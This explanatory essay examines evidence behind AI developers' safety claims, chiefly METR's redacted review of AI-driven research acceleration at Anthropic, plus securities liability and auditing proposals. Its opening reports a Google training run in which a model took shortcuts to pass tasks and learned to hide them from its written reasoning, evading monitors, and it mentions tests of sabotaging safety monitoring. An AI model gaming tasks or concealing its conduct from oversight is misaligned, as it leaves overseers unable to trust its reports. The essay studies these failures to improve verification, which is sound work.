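A metric can also stop working because of something the developer does to the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer. Taking a shortcut means getting credit without properly doing the task, such as by making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault.

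The shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 percent, so anyone who measured the problem by reading the model's reasoning would have reported a large improvement. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The penalty had taught the model, at least in part, not to mention shortcuts in its reasoning.

How misleading the 61 percent drop is depends on whether 11.2 and 36.4 percent are shares of all shortcuts or of all tasks. If they are shares of all shortcuts, and both measurements cover the same tasks, then about 89 of every 100 shortcuts before the penalty were open and 11 were hidden. Afterwards there would be about 35 open and 20 hidden. The total would have fallen by 45 percent, not 61, and hidden shortcuts, which a monitor is likely to miss, would have risen by more than three-quarters. If the percentages are shares of all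 tasks, hidden shortcuts more than tripled, and the total would have risen if the model had originally taken open shortcuts in fewer than about 41 percent of tasks.

Either way, a complete and honest report of the 61 percent would have given the wrong impression. More test items or a better confidence interval would not have corrected it, because the error came from the limits of what the test could detect. Google needed a second measurement that did not depend on the model's own account, such as checking the finished work for shortcuts and then checking whether the reasoning mentioned each one. A regulator could ask for a similar measurement whenever a developer's claim relies on what a model writes about itself.

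Google had little to gain from revealing a mistake in its own training, which makes the account more believable. Evidence law uses the same reasoning when it admits some hearsay because the statement was against the speaker's interest. But the admission did not hurt Google much, and it also supported Google's usual practice, since Google presented the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

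Google's candor about one run also doesn't show that the favorable results in the same document are correct. Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, and that claim needs its own evidence. The training accident suggests asking whether the testers checked what the model did or only what it wrote. Outsiders could seldom answer that from a published summary and would need internal data of the kind Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR in 2026.

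## METR's review of Anthropic: an outside check using internal data

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff used Anthropic's internal data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

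The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held around 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and staff's use of AI. The scores covered models that Anthropic had not released. But Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that METR neither requested nor received access to those models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR's work was therefore closer to an accountant's review of a company's books than to a laboratory test of its product.

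### How METR arrived at "around twice"

The public part of the estimate depends on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score per model. In its main analysis, METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
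|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, and METR thought most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. To explain the 1.4, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

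The ratio also depends on the baseline. If the 10 points a year came from an unusually slow stretch and Anthropic's normal pace was 13, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR raised this possibility itself, and noted that Anthropic's models are getting close to the top scores on many of the benchmarks.

METR also used the evidence that Anthropic redacted in reaching its overall judgment. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. METR is unsure how far the finding extends to messier work.

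METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current increase, which would put progress without AI at roughly 1.2 times the old rate. The 80 percent figure has the least public evidence behind it. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

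In informal polls on Slack, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a figure of about that size is what a doubling would require. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The argument goes like this:

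1. Overall progress comes from better algorithms as well as more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labor. If the two matter equally and only labor speeds up, labor has to speed up by the square of that number, or about four to nine times.
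3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speed-up needed by now may be around ten times.

The calculation shows that the poll and METR's estimate can both be right, but it is weak corroboration. Cotra also considers much higher or lower numbers plausible, so a poll result of 6 or 20 would have fit nearly as well.

### What Anthropic had said itself

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold at that factor. By Cotra's summary, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI.

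METR also read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, that version's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of that version's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

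The public sentence was defensible as a statement of the central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty, so a reader would have taken "not yet" as a firm answer. The measurement was too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

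In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. This share of work is hard to convert into a speed-up. If Claude had done that 26 percent instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, the company would have finished in 74 percent of the time, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the figure does not contradict a doubling.

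Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the 26 percent. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models scored their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Deciding who led a project is a different task, but Claude could similarly overrate its own part. The rise since February is better evidence than the 26 percent figure itself, provided the same model rated both months under the same instructions. Anthropic could check the figure by having people rate a sample without seeing Claude's ratings.

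### The same claim, made to investors

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. In early November, it said in its registration statement that it "may imminently meet" the policy threshold. In an amended version on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

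A false statement in this document carries much more legal risk for the company than one in a blog post. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or misleading omission when it took effect. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, and the company cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful. Directors and underwriters can avoid liability that way, so they have a reason to investigate. The statutory protection for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even an opinion can create liability if omitting facts about its basis makes it misleading.

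Liability might also help explain why companies are careful with the word "may." In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, the Ninth Circuit held that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if the risk has already materialized.

For these reasons, the filing is better evidence than the August report that Anthropic's management takes the acceleration seriously, but it is not neutral. Companies tend to warn too much, because investors often sue over a risk that a company left out and seldom over a warning that proved unnecessary. Fast progress also makes an AI company's shares more attractive to investors. The amended wording is based on an expectation, which is hard to prove false and does not confirm METR's finding about the pace Anthropic had already reached. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but METR's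 baseline was an average over 19 months, while the policy's is the fastest sustained rate.

### What the redactions leave

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, but METR could tell readers that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on it. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR wrote that readers therefore have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

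Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." That is believable, since a rival that knew which methods had worked could skip the ones that had not, and Anthropic has been arguing that the whole industry should slow down. But the redactions also protect its profits, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each reason influenced the decision. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, called the material "highly commercially sensitive" in a letter to a British parliamentary committee, and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify.

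An official with only the public version could still conclude that Anthropic's measured progress had sped up, since every ratio METR published is above 1. The public evidence is consistent with a doubling, but also with a much smaller increase. The official would have to rely mainly on METR's word for the claim that AI caused most of the increase.

In an American court that would probably not be enough. Rule 705 lets an expert give an opinion without first setting out the data, but the other side can demand the data on cross-examination. A METR researcher who refused to explain the 80 percent would be asking the judge to accept it on authority, which a judge need not do under *Joiner*. A plaintiff suing Anthropic might more easily get the general conclusions admitted. According to White's letter, Anthropic broadly agrees with them, and the hearsay rule does not exclude a statement that the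 opposing party has adopted as true.

Courts sometimes infer that a party withheld evidence because it was unfavorable. That inference is poorly suited to Anthropic's redactions, because Anthropic had no duty to publish the redacted material and METR saw it before reaching its conclusions. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations," so another reader might have reached different conclusions.

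### Who else could read it

The British committee is testing one alternative to publication, which is confidential disclosure. On November 27 its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full report or an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). White refused on December 4. Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that a good reason not to publish something does not justify keeping it from a committee of Parliament.

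He has a point. The harm Anthropic describes comes from rivals learning its methods, and a confidential copy would carry that risk only if someone leaked it. Members of Parliament probably couldn't judge data on model training by themselves, so they would need specialists, such as those at the UK's AI Security Institute. The public would still have to trust somebody's word, but it would have a second opinion on the same evidence from people who do not depend on METR. In the United States, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

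An opponent's experts would test the evidence harder if it were filed under seal in court, because they would have a strong incentive to find mistakes. New Jersey judges relied on a similar confidentiality arrangement, a protective order, when they gave a defendant access to DNA software. But a sealed filing requires a lawsuit, such as one by shareholders over the registration statement, and many of the people qualified to read the material work for Anthropic's competitors.

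The easiest option is for the reviewer to state whether the redactions matter. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, a METR employee, listed what METR had left out and said that none of it had affected the conclusions. Given that assurance, a reader who trusts METR loses little from the redactions. In its review of Anthropic, METR had to report that some of the omitted information had affected its conclusions. It could make such a statement more useful by adding what it would have concluded from the public evidence alone, so that readers could see how much of the estimate they were taking on trust.

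A confidential reader seems the best of the three for a legislature deciding whether to regulate, since the review needs no lawsuit and can be done in weeks. Before holding a company liable, a court should insist that the other side see the evidence.

### How independent METR was

METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. It had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but less control over what it reviewed. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so there is no sign that a bad result was the reason. Still, a company that can remove a topic partway through a review has some influence over what the evaluator finds.

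One member of the team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague with no such conflict to review that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could lead companies to deny it access in the future.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. The essay cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. It also says that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Gyges wrote in September, before METR publicly disagreed with the August risk report. That disagreement is some evidence that METR will criticize Anthropic when it sees a reason to. The objection about authority is stronger. METR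 can inform the public, but it does not have the power over Anthropic that a bank supervisor has over a bank, so it cannot compel Anthropic to hand over a document or delay a model.

The review's dependence on company data is harder to fix with better rules on conflicts of interest. If Anthropic had miscalculated a score or withheld an unfavorable metric, METR might not have noticed. Anthropic has since expanded METR's access. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require redactions.

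METR's earlier reviews mostly checked arguments that Anthropic had already written. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

METR's review of the February 2026 risk report was the most critical. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from a Claude model automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The staff survey that Anthropic cited was too small, its questions were too coarse, and the company had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Someone who read only the risk report could not have found the miscounted response.

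Government evaluators can sometimes avoid relying on a company's measurements by running the model themselves. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The institute built the test and counted the results itself. It also disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra starting access and that the network had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence about well-defended companies. Such a test could not have answered METR's question, because the evidence of how fast a company's research is moving is in its internal records. The institute, too, relies on voluntary cooperation, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out.

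### Proposals for accredited auditors

Byrne's committee lists ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of independent verification and of legal powers to access models. Anthropic and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The Illinois audit law and the House draft on licensed auditing organizations would write something like that pledge into law.

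Financial auditing is the usual model for outside checks. An outside accounting firm must sign the accounts in Anthropic's registration statement, and a federal board inspects that firm. American law bars the firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. By contrast, nobody outside Anthropic had to sign its statement about the policy threshold.

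*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) identifies a serious weakness in the comparison. Accountants check a company's books against agreed standards, but no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and AI companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could verify. Licensing auditors would not establish what they should measure. Cotra would rather have companies publish their evidence, so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards. Anthropic's redactions suggest how much a company may hold back when publication is voluntary.

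Auditors could do a narrower job in the meantime, if a regulator assigned them and the law gave them access that a company could not withdraw. They could recompute published figures from the raw data, list the tests that a company ran but did not report, and compare its public statements with its private ones. Such checks do not require a settled science of AI risk, and METR used them to catch the missing survey response and the gap between "not yet" and 1.97.
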